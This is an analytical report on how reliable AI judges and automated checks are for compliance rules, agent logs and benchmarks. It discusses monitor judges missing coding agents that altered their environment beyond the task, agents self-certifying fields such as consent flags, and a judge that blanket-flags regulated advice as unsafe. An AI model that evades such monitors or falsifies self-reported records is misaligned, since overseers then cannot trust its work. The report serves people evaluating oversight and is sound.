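The lowest kappa, 0.20, is between GPT-4o and Llama on the regulatory conditions. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 conditions checkable, and Llama called 145 checkable, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. They gave the same label to 123 conditions, or 53%. The two models seem to agree fairly well on which conditions are the most checkable and to disagree on where to draw the line. This is a milder failure than sorting at random, but a bank still has to choose one of the two lists.

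Choosing the more cautious model doesn't solve the problem, because which model is more cautious can depend on the set of rules.

| Model | Over-claims, regulatory text | Under-claims, regulatory text | Over-claims, agent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

Over-claims are given as a share of the conditions that need judgment, and under-claims as a share of the checkable ones. Some entries are calculated from other figures in the study. All four models over-claimed more on the agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that those rules look mechanical because they name data fields. One forbids the agent from setting "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can read the field, but the agent fills it in, so the program would only confirm that the agent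 claims to have consent.

#### How far unanimity helps

A cautious user might trust only the conditions that all four models call checkable. On regulatory text, 32 of these 33 conditions were correct, a precision of 97%, but they made up only 21% of the checkable conditions. On the agent's rules, 34 of 41 were correct, or 83%. Opus, the most cautious model on those rules, wrongly called seven conditions checkable, and the other three models made the same mistake on all seven.

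The drop from 97% to 83% depends heavily on Rhodes's decision to count mixed conditions, which the rule set grades with both a program and a judge, as needing judgment. They make up 20 of the 24 agent conditions he puts in that category. If they counted as checkable, only four judgment conditions would remain, and Opus wrongly labeled one of those checkable. At most one of the 41 unanimous labels would then be wrong, so precision would be about 98% or higher. Rhodes's convention is safer, because a program alone would leave part of a mixed condition unexamined. But the result is mainly evidence that models overlook the part of a mixed condition that needs judgment, and it is much weaker evidence about conditions that need judgment throughout.

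Another weakness is that models assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text. As a check, one person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' labels. Agreement between the models was again low (kappa 0.34–0.48), but all four now erred mainly in the same direction, under-claiming 45–85% of the checkable rules and over-claiming only 3–18% of the rest. The human labels support the finding that models disagree, but not that they err in opposite directions on regulatory text. Rhodes attributes the difference to his use of whole rules, which seldom reduce to a fixed procedure.

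He is also the study's only author and works at a company in the field, Confidential Core AI. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, so the results may not describe the models available in late 2026. He did test a model trained to reason before answering, and it over-claimed on 41% of the regulatory judgment conditions and 92% of the agent ones. But that model had only 14 billion parameters, so its failure is weak support for his claim that the problem won't disappear as models get larger.

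#### A more detailed rubric

The more detailed rubric contained a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. With it, the models went from split to unanimous on 71 regulatory conditions. Their new consensus matched the reference label on 41 of these (58%), compared with 35 (49%) for a majority vote under the short rubric. Calling every condition checkable would have matched on 53 (75%). Where the models had agreed without the extra detail, they matched the reference label 89% of the time.

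When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones, accuracy on the newly unanimous conditions was 76%, and the set of conditions changed substantially. So the detail improved accuracy somewhat, but how much depended on which examples the author chose. Nearly all the errors were under-claims, which a bank concerned mainly with missed violations might accept. The more detailed rubric didn't reduce disagreement on the agent's rules.

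### Testing the program instead of trusting the label

Rhodes first tried admitting a program whenever it matched a reference judge on every test case, which meant the program also had to match any mistakes the judge made. Of the 43 EU AI Act conditions that qualified, 34 (79%) were truly checkable. But on 16 of the 43, the judge always gave the same verdict, so a program could match it without examining anything. On the other 27, precision was 67%, barely above the 62% base rate.

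His proposed remedy, COVER, tests how the program behaves:

1. Several models label each condition, and those that all of them call checkable go first. The others can follow if there is time.
2. A model writes a check, which consists of named facts to find in the record and a rule for combining them. When the check runs, a model may extract the facts, but code applies the rule.
3. The check fails if its rule only repeats a single fact. A check for DISCLOSURE that asks for "conflict_is_material" and returns the answer has handed the whole judgment back to the model that extracts the fact.
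4. Enough of the facts must come from fields that the agent can't write. The mail server's record of when a letter left would count, but the agent's own note that it sent the letter wouldn't.
5. Changing a fact must change the verdict in at least one case. This excludes checks that always pass.
6. The verdict must stay the same in enough cases when a fixed procedure rewords the record without changing its meaning.

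If the check passes every test, it replaces the judge for that condition. If it fails or crashes, the condition goes to a judge.

The tests are sensible, but the results are modest. With 36 synthetic records, COVER admitted 20 of the 73 agent conditions, and 17 of the 20 (85%) were truly checkable. Unanimity alone had admitted 41, of which 83% were checkable. The samples are too small to show whether those rates differ, and COVER avoided only half as many judge calls. Rhodes reports that it missed the target he had set for it. A check can also pass every test while covering only part of its condition. One obligation in the study had three clauses, and its check covered one.

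### Are the conditions simply ambiguous?

Rhodes doubts that the models disagree because the conditions are ambiguous and would divide people too. He argues that ambiguity should make models hedge without leaning in a particular direction, and that each model's answers should at least be consistent. But the models gave firm and opposite answers, and some changed their answers when he put the same condition in a neutral template. Opus changed its label on 33% of the contested conditions and 5% of the clear ones, and GPT-4o changed its label on 44% of the contested and 7% of the clear.

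Most of this reply is unconvincing. The models gave firm answers because the instructions forbade hedging. One would expect a steady lean from strict and lenient readers of the same ambiguous text, and small changes in wording can tip a forced choice on a borderline case. Sonnet and Llama showed no clear increase on contested conditions under the template test. Having several people label each condition independently would provide better evidence, and Rhodes names this as the most useful improvement to his study.

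His better argument allows for his concession that some conditions have no correct label. If a condition does have one, no single model in his study found it reliably, and if it doesn't, a single model's firm answer means nothing. Letting one model decide would be a mistake in both cases.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model applying a criterion with several legitimate readings has to choose one. "Material" might mean material to a typical customer or to the customer receiving the letter. If the bank sends the condition straight to a judge after the sorting, the judge will apply one reading, and the bank may never learn which. A compliance officer should first choose the reading and write it into the judge's instructions, even if she never decides an individual letter.

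### Sorting once

Rhodes argues that people can't sort conditions by whether they are checkable, because the sorting recurs for every condition of every rule on every action. But he also holds that whether a condition is checkable doesn't vary from case to case. If so, one label can serve every later action, and COVER itself keeps each check after admitting it. He estimates that thousands of US federal restrictions apply to one firm. At two minutes each, one person could sort 3,000 conditions in 100 hours, a tenth of the time officers would need to check one month of DISCLOSURE letters.

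Someone would have to redo part of the sorting when a rule or the records behind a check change, for example if the bank moved its commission data into a field that the agent can edit. People will also sort some conditions wrongly. If their time is short, they should first review the conditions that are about to go to a program, including those on which every model agrees, because wrongly sending a condition to a program removes the judge that might have caught the error.

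## How reliable AI judges are on different kinds of task

When no program can check whether a condition is met, the bank has to rely on a judge and needs to know how often that judge will be right. Researchers measure this with a meta-evaluation, which compares a judge's verdicts with labels they trust. Agreement ranges from near-perfect to no better than chance, sometimes for the same judge in the same study.

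### How researchers test a judge

A meta-evaluation needs a set of items, a trusted label for each, a statistic for how well the AI judge's verdicts match the labels, and a human ceiling, which is the score a competent person would get on the same measure. Each of these choices can change the result.

A study's items determine which of the judge's errors it can detect. If only one item in 200 is bad, the study can measure how often the judge raises false alarms, but it has too few bad items to show reliably how often the judge catches bad work.

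The labels may come from an answer key, an expert or a majority of several annotators. How researchers collect them also matters. An expert who grades an answer before seeing the judge's score provides independent evidence, but one who is asked whether she agrees with the score may be swayed by it.

Many studies report Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works for any number of raters and tolerates missing labels:

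$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D_o* is the observed disagreement and *D_e* is the disagreement to expect by chance. The scale is the same as kappa's.

Studies often leave out the score a person would get on the same task. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual annotators also disagree with the majority label, so nobody can tell whether a judge's score is good without this comparison. Suppose three compliance officers each judge 80% of DISCLOSURE letters correctly and make their mistakes independently, and the bank treats their majority verdict as the truth. The majority is right about 89.6% of letters, so a judge that never made a mistake would score only 89.6%. A fourth, equally accurate officer would score 73.8%, so a judge that scores 74% is as good as an officer, even though its score looks poor.

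Each of the original three officers matches the majority on 84% of letters because her own vote helps decide it. Comparing the judge with one of them would make the judge look ten points worse when the two are equally good.

### Answers that are right or wrong

One might expect AI judges to do best when every answer is either right or wrong. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested how much a second model can reveal about such answers without an answer key. One model answers a question, a second reads the answer, and the researchers calculate how low a probability the second model assigns to the answer's tokens, on average. If the probability is low, the answer may be wrong.

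The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the surprise score averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model clearly adds information, but the right answer still gets the higher surprise score in about a quarter of such pairs.

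The signal was weaker on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Qwen-7B solves 90% of these problems itself, but its surprise at the answers of a much smaller model, Llama-1B, gave an AUROC of only 0.65. This is probably because the measure averages over a whole solution, where one wrong number makes little difference. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026. Asking these small models directly whether an answer was correct was far less informative than measuring their surprise.

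Even when every item has a definite label, a judge can fail because it lacks the facts that determine the label. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, asked GPT-4o to label 1,825 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. It matched the site's label 37.75% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing, and called 83% of the 385 hard problems easy. A conventional statistical model scored 86%, but it had each problem's input-size limits and the share of submissions that succeed, which the researchers withheld from GPT-4o. The comparison is therefore unfair to GPT-4o, but it suggests that a judge's accuracy depends partly on the information the user gives it. In ANSWER KEY, the judge has the reference answer and only needs to recognize a match, which should be much easier than the tasks in these two studies.

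### Rules and conduct in agents' logs

Judges that monitor AI agents have to read logs of what the agents did. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, three annotators independently labeled 200 runs by coding agents on four criteria, and the majority decided each label:

- **File reading:** whether the agent read every file on a given list and no others.
- **Instruction following:** whether it completed the whole task.
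- **Environment integrity:** whether it changed the computer's setup more than the task required, for example by installing packages.
- **Resource exhaustion:** whether it wasted computing resources, for example by repeating a failing command.

Three models then judged the same runs. The table gives each judge's raw agreement with the human labels, with Cohen's kappa in parentheses.

| Judge | File reading | Instruction following | Environment integrity | Resource exhaustion |
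|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5% (0.85) | 72.0% (0.37) | 92.5% (−0.01) | 93.5% (−0.02) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% (0.08) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% (−0.01) | 70.5% (−0.03) | 74.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

The paper describes agreement as strong on every criterion except instruction following, which requires the judge to follow a long log from start to finish. Kappa supports this only for Gemini-3-Flash on file reading. The other two judges' 85% agreement is about what they would have scored by giving every run the more common label.

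The counts behind the last two columns can be calculated from the percentages and kappas. For environment integrity, the annotators found a violation in one of the 200 runs, and all three judges missed it. Gemini-3-Flash flagged 14 other runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 3, and DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 51. For resource exhaustion, the annotators found three violations. Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught none, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught two but also flagged 103 runs that the annotators had cleared.

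One to three violations are too few to estimate how often a judge catches them. The false alarms are more informative, because the benchmark uses Gemini-3-Flash to produce its main results, and Gemini-3-Flash wrongly flagged about 7% of the validation runs. False alarms at that rate can't explain the finding that an agent compromised its environment in 53% of runs on one group of tasks, but they could explain many of the benchmark's other figures for this criterion, most of which are below 10%.

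This assumes that the annotators were right. The judges' written reasoning shows that the disagreements were mostly in runs with unusually long logs, where a person could also overlook a command. To check the annotators' labels, someone would have to find out what the agent did in the 15 runs on which Gemini-3-Flash and the annotators disagreed about environment integrity. This would take far less work than labeling another 200 runs.

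### Safety and harm

Whether a response is safe is more open to interpretation than whether an agent opened a file. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a May 2026 study by Canada's National Research Council, compared six judges on GPT-4o-Mini's responses to two groups of requests. One group had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other had 56 requests involving more obvious harm, such as violence and crime. The judges answered yes or no on six criteria. The table shows how well they agreed with one another in English, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, with raw agreement in parentheses.

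| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Safety | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Warnings | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Explanation | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

The study has no trusted labels, so it measures consistency, not accuracy. But disagreement still sets a minimum error rate, because if each response has one correct verdict, one judge must be wrong whenever two disagree. On safety, pairs of judges disagreed about regulated advice 26% of the time, so the average judge was wrong on at least 13% of the responses. For overt harm, the minimum is 4%. The true error rates could be much higher, since judges can agree on a wrong verdict.

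Much of the disagreement about advice may come from one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. If it rejected 70% of them and the other five judges approved everything, the average pair would agree 77% of the time, close to the observed figure. In that case, the main problem is that nobody told the judges whether "safe" means harmless in content or appropriate for a language model to say. A user can fix this by stating the intended meaning in the instructions.

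A judge can be perfectly consistent without being useful. GPT-4o-Mini, judging responses it had written itself, gave the same safety verdict on every piece of regulated advice in all six languages tested. A judge that always gives the same verdict can't separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

The researchers also read a sample of verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash in English and Hindi. The model was better at noticing appropriate content than at noticing omissions. In one case, it called an English response without warnings safe but called the Hindi translation unsafe because the warnings were missing. This is a bad sign for DISCLOSURE, where the judge mainly has to notice what a letter leaves out. The judges in this study were mostly small or older models, so the bank should test its own judge on letters with known omissions before assuming it has the same weakness.

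### Expert domains

*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the international code for shipping dangerous goods, which specifies, for example, which chemicals must be kept apart. One part of the test had 360 open-ended questions, and Gemini-2.5-Flash graded each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

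To validate the judge, the researchers had it score 90 answers from three strong models on five qualities, each from 1 to 5, with a written explanation. Two experts then reviewed 100 of the 450 scores. One expert rated their agreement with the score at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 74% of cases, and the other did so in 71%. Agreement between the experts (kappa) was 0.79 on whether the scores were valid and 0.12 on whether the explanations were precise, plausible or incorrect.

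The 0.79 measures how far the two experts agreed with each other about the scores, not how far they agreed with the judge. They broadly agreed on which scores were acceptable, but each withheld endorsement from more than a quarter of the judge's scores. The two kappas aren't directly comparable, because the one for scores gives partial credit for near misses and the one for explanations doesn't. The experts gave explanations the same rating 66% of the time, compared with 61% expected by chance. This low agreement matters because people reviewing a judge's work often rely on its explanations.

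The study design doesn't support Thomas and colleagues' conclusion that the judge closely tracks human grading. The experts rated the judge's scores without grading the answers independently. Three of the five qualities (relevance and conciseness, clarity, and coherence) have little to do with whether an answer is correct. The validation also used a different scale from the benchmark and left out the weaker models, some of which score below 30% on the open-ended questions. The experts could have tested the judge more directly, probably with no more work, by grading 100 answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect without seeing the judge's grades.

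### Subjective quality and the human ceiling

People often disagree about subjective qualities, such as whether a response is culturally sensitive, and when they do, a judge can't agree closely with all of them. Tabib and Deedar cite an earlier comparison, JUDGE-BENCH, in which models' agreement with people varied widely from task to task. The natural standard for subjective tasks is whether the judge does as well as another person would.

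Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this standard into a formal test for replacing human annotators:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, she calculates what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
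3. She counts how often the judge matched the others at least as well as that person did, and how often that person matched them at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. She tests whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the extra cost of human labels.
5. She repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests, since several tests give the judge several chances to win by luck.
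6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

In symbols, if ρᶠ is the judge's rate and ρʰ is the person's, the judge wins when the data reject the hypothesis that

$$\rho^f \le \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

Suppose three officers label 100 DISCLOSURE letters, and the researcher sets the first officer aside. The judge and this officer give the same verdict on 80 letters. On the other 20, both remaining officers side with the judge 6 times and with the first officer 9 times, and they split 5 times. The judge's rate is then (80 + 5 + 6) / 100, or 0.91, and the officer's is 0.94. With the allowance ε set at 0.15, the judge needs to be significantly above 0.79, and it is. With ε at zero, it would fail. Because the result depends on ε, the bank should choose its value before seeing the data.

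Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, using four prompting methods. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one method, though with so many models and methods there were many chances to pass on each dataset.

#### What the test leaves out

The basic test can pass a judge that never rejects anything. Suppose that 5 of the 100 letters are deficient and all three officers identify exactly those five. A judge that approves every letter matches the officers on 95 letters, so its rate is 0.95 and each officer's is 1.00. With ε at 0.15, it counts as beating all three officers and passes without identifying a single deficient letter. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem of unbalanced labels and propose a modified version of the test to address it. They also propose versions for comparison with a single expert, for annotators of unequal quality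 and for tasks where minority opinions matter.

The newer AltRA-Test, whose authors include all three from the original test, would catch this rubber stamp. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a small panel of human labels for each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and measures how much the panel's agreement falls. The judge passes if the fall is reliably smaller than a margin, which by default allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. In the example, the officers agree perfectly, so their agreement score (alpha) is 1 and the margin is zero. The rubber stamp fails because replacing one officer with it lowers alpha to about 0.48.

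This test also works when different people label different items, as they often do in large projects. Omar and colleagues ran it on 18 models and 20 datasets covering text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each judge, they passed in 95 (47%). The result depended mainly on the dataset. Trying five prompts and keeping the best also gives a bad judge up to five chances to pass by luck, so it is safer to choose the prompt on one set of items and run the test on another.

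Both tests compare the judge with a single annotator, but users often want to replace the whole panel. In the earlier example, each officer was wrong on 20% of letters and the three-officer majority was wrong on 10.4%. A judge as good as one officer could pass, and if the bank then replaced all three officers with it, the error rate would roughly double. Like any comparison with human labels, both tests also miss mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that level annotators share too little opinion for a judge to match.

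### Does verifiability predict accuracy?

Some of the evidence fits the idea that AI judges are more accurate on conditions that are easier to verify. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 when it checked a log against a list of files, but 0.37 when it decided whether an agent had completed its task. The six safety judges agreed well on whether a response to a violent request was a refusal (0.90) and hardly at all on whether it was culturally sensitive (0.03).

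However, on the same crisp file-reading criterion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did little or no better than chance. Whether an agent installed an unnecessary package also seems fairly crisp, but none of the three judges caught the one violation of environment integrity. A crisp condition therefore seems to make high accuracy possible without guaranteeing it for any particular judge. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of verifiability, because the criteria also differ in how rare violations are and how much of the log the judge has to read.

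Difficulty matters too, but it affects the two kinds of error differently. *Variation in Verification* found that models accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers had no predictable relationship with difficulty. A user who moves a judge to harder problems should therefore expect it to reject more correct answers, but can't assume that it will accept fewer wrong answers on easy problems.

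Judges were more likely to pass a wrong answer when a stronger model had written it, even though the answers weren't written to get past the judge. A plausible reason is that stronger models avoid obvious mistakes, so the errors they still make are mostly subtle.

Improving the model being judged can therefore make the judge's past results misleading. In the DISCLOSURE example, the judge caught 40% of the month's 500 deficient letters, so 300 went out. Suppose the bank upgrades its agent and only 400 letters are deficient, but the judge now catches 20% of them. Then 320 deficient letters go out, more than before the upgrade. Nobody would notice this from the judge's agreement with the officers, which would still be about 95%.

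A stronger judge may help, but *Variation in Verification* found that the benefit depends on the problem's difficulty. Judges that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, but the relationship was roughly linear only for problems of medium difficulty. Gorbett and Jana found no significant correlation on MMLU between the signal's quality and how much stronger the second model was. One of their best results came from two same-sized models from different developers. They tested few pairs, so this is weak evidence that strength doesn't matter, but it suggests that a judge from a different developer can be as useful as a bigger one.

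### What an average agreement figure can't justify

A judge's average agreement across several criteria can't justify delegating any one of them to it. Across the four coding-agent criteria, Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the annotators 88.6% of the time on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.4%. But on file reading, the only criterion where any judge did well, Gemini's kappa was 0.85 and Claude's was 0.08.

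An average score can also hide failures on the cases that matter most. Thomas and colleagues make this argument about models that answer questions on dangerous goods. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested, correctly identified whether a substance is a marine pollutant every time, but it gave the right stowage code, which governs where on a ship the substance may go, only 51.5% of the time. The benchmark's experts consider stowage one of the most dangerous areas to get wrong. If the same model judged stowage decisions without a reference table, its average score would be a poor guide to its accuracy.

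For DISCLOSURE, the bank would need enough deficient letters of each type to estimate separate catch rates for undisclosed commissions, family ties and misleading wording. Only about 5% of letters are deficient, so 100 randomly chosen letters would contain about five, too few for even one type. The bank would have to add letters with deliberate omissions, which might be easier to catch than its agent's accidental ones.

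A single agreement figure is more useful in ANSWER KEY, because the items are alike and the labels are reliable. RELEASE has no such figure, because it involves only three decisions a year. Collecting the 100 items that Omar and colleagues suggest would take 33 years, and the models being judged would have changed completely long before then.

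## Stakes, reversibility and late discovery of errors

Even if the bank knows how often its judge is wrong, it still has to work out how much the mistakes matter. That depends on the stakes, how reversible the harm is, and the detection lag (the time between a wrong verdict and its discovery).

In ordinary cases, a mistake's severity, its reversibility and how late it is discovered often vary separately. They are easy to confuse because the worst mistakes tend to be severe, permanent and hidden. If a judge approves a newsletter with a misspelled name, nobody can unsend it, but the harm is trivial. If a monitor wrongly freezes a customer's account the day before her rent is due, the harm is serious, but she will call within the hour and the bank can unfreeze the account. If a judge passes a disclosure letter that omits a commission, the customer may hold the fund for years without finding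 out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems hand tasks to one another, also lists the severity of a failure and the reversibility of its effects as separate task characteristics.

High stakes, irreversibility and late discovery of errors are worth distinguishing because each has its own remedy, and none of the remedies requires a better evaluator. For example, a bank that uses an AI evaluator to check its letters to customers can lower the stakes by limiting what a verdict triggers, make mistakes more reversible by letting customers cancel, and find errors sooner by reviewing letters more often.

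### Stakes depend on what the verdict triggers

Suppose the bank's judge rates letters for adequacy. The consequences of a wrong verdict depend on how the bank uses the ratings, even if the judge, the letters and the error rate stay the same. If the bank only plots the monthly pass rate on a dashboard, a wrong verdict changes that rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. If the verdict decides whether the letter goes out, a customer may buy a fund on incomplete information. If the bank uses the pass rate to decide whether the agent can write to customers in every branch, a small bias in the judge could affect all of them.

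SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real problem reports in open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and a program checks it with tests that the model hasn't seen. Developers quoted the scores when they announced new models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company also used SWE-bench as one of several measures of how autonomously its models could act, under its policy on catastrophic risks. When a test rejects a correct patch, the model loses a fraction of a point on a leaderboard. In a risk assessment, the same rejection makes the model look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous than making it look more capable.

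A measurement error can cause a wrong decision when it moves a score across a threshold. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 80% of the tasks, and the tests for 15% of the tasks reject every correct solution. A model that correctly solves 90% of the tasks, including 90% of those with faulty tests, will score 76.5% and won't get the extra safeguards. The same faulty tests would not change the decision about a model that correctly solves half of the tasks, since it is below the threshold anyway.

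Evidence that an AI judge is good enough for a dashboard does not show that it is good enough for a release decision. This is easy to miss because a manager can turn a dashboard figure into a release requirement by adding one line to a policy, without telling the people who tested the judge.

### How wrong passes accumulate

In the earlier example, 5% of DISCLOSURE letters were deficient and the judge missed 60% of them. Suppose the bank has since improved both its agent and its judge, so that 2% of letters are deficient and the judge misses 15% of those. The number of deficient letters that go out before anyone discovers the problem is

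$$N = n \times d \times m \times T$$

where *n* is the number of letters a month, *d* is the share that are deficient, *m* is the share of deficient letters that the judge misses, and *T* is the number of months until discovery. The first three multiply to 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.15, or 30 wrong passes a month.

The harm from wrong passes depends partly on how quickly the bank finds them. The table assumes that each review finds every wrong pass made since the previous review, and that customers can cancel a purchase free of charge within 30 days of the letter.

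| Time between reviews | Wrong passes by the next review | Average time undiscovered | Customers who can still cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | About 7 | 3.5 days | All 7 |
| One month | 30 | 15 days | All 30, some only just |
| Three months | 90 | 6–7 weeks | About 30 |
| One year | 360 | 6 months | About 30 |

With a yearly review, the bank finds about 330 of the 360 letters too late for the customer to cancel. The delay makes a reversible mistake irreversible, or at least expensive to correct.

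Weekly review reduces the number of wrong passes only if the officers use what they find to fix the judge. If they only correct the letters they find, the judge will still pass about 360 deficient letters over the year, whereas fixing its blind spot after the first week could stop the total at about 7.

The assumption that a review finds every error is optimistic. An officer who reads only a sample, or who overlooks the same conflicts as the judge, will miss some wrong passes, either until a later review or for good. Customers are unlikely to find them either, because they usually can't tell what an incomplete letter omits. A wrong rejection is easier to notice, because someone has to deal with the rejected letter.

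### Fixed checks that were wrong for months

Mistakes in a fixed check can go unnoticed for a long time, even though it applies the same test every time and its owners can inspect it. Three well-known benchmarks, all graded by programs, still contained many faulty items long after experts had reviewed them.

| Benchmark | Review at or before release | Faulty items found later | Time from release to discovery |
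|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Three developers per task | At least 82 of 500 (16%) | 18 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | Human verification of every task | About 30% of 731 | 10 months |
| FrontierMath | Peer review by mathematicians | 147 of 350 (42%) | 18 months |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each audit counted different faults.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix problems in an older benchmark. It had 93 developers screen the tasks and excluded any task in which at least one of the three reviewers found a serious flaw. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests require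 a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-bench Verified* and found errors in 82 of them, or 59.4%. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. At least 16% of the 500 tasks have errors, and the share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs the benchmark, had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. It now labels its page for the evaluation "Flawed".

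An audit of failures is also a poor way to find wrong passes. If a task's tests are too weak, o3 would probably have passed them, so OpenAI would not have selected the task. METR (2026) asked maintainers of three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review passing patches, and the maintainers would not merge many of them. Some of the rejected patches may have worked, since a maintainer can also reject code for its style.

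When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The paper that introduced it, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), described all its tasks as "human-verified". Five months after recommending it, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An AI-assisted review had found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers had found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken covers both tests that are too strict and tests that are too lax, and it is not the share of verdicts that were wrong. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, which would be impossible if no solution could pass 30% of them.

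The same caution applies to an even larger figure from October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). They changed only the grading files for 223 of these, for example to stop the tests from running out of memory, and another 15 repairs corrected no defect.

Their work also helps explain why faults stay hidden. They first had an AI agent compare each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. They then ran strong coding agents on every task and investigated the failures, which revealed 39 faulty tasks that the first audit had missed. One task asked for a list of installed applications without saying whether to keep the ".app" at the end of a name. Two agents reported "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". An agent too weak to produce the list could not have exposed this problem. The time it takes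 to discover a faulty check can therefore depend on the quality of the work being judged, and some faults will appear only after the models improve.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, relies on reference answers instead of tests. When it launched in November 2024, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, released that June, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Epoch AI had added some problems after the launch, so any errors in those had gone undetected for less time.

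The gap between 5% and 42% may partly reflect different definitions of an error. But a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, so a second reviewer could easily approve a wrong answer after a shorter look. Random sampling doesn't correct for mistakes the reviewers can't find.

OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified because progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the models or the tests were the cause. The bank has no such warning sign, because if its judge keeps missing the same conflicts, the pass rate will look healthy and steady. Detection lags may shrink now that AI models can inspect tests and reference answers with little effort, as OpenAI suggests, but someone still has to decide to run the inspection.

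### When a reversible error becomes permanent

A wrong mark in ANSWER KEY is easy to reverse. The teacher corrects the reference answer and runs the judge again on the saved work. But a decision based on the marks may be irreversible. If the school used them in September to place a student in a lower mathematics class, correcting them in June can't undo the year she spent there.

Training a model on the verdicts has a similar effect. Suppose the bank trains the next version of its agent on a year of letters that the judge passed, including the 360 deficient ones. These make up about 0.3% of the passed letters and may do little damage if their faults are random. But suppose all 360 omit an adviser's family tie to a fund manager, and only 40 other letters that year disclosed one. Then 90% of the letters involving such a tie would teach the agent to omit it.

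Deleting the 360 verdicts from the bank's records would no longer undo their effects, because training changes many of the model's internal numbers together and nobody can pick out and reverse the changes that came from one letter. The bank could return to the previous version and retrain it on corrected data, if it had kept both that version and the data. Meanwhile, the new agent would have been writing 10,000 letters a month, and the bank might have used some of those to train its successor, so the error would take more and more work to reverse, though it would remain reversible in principle.

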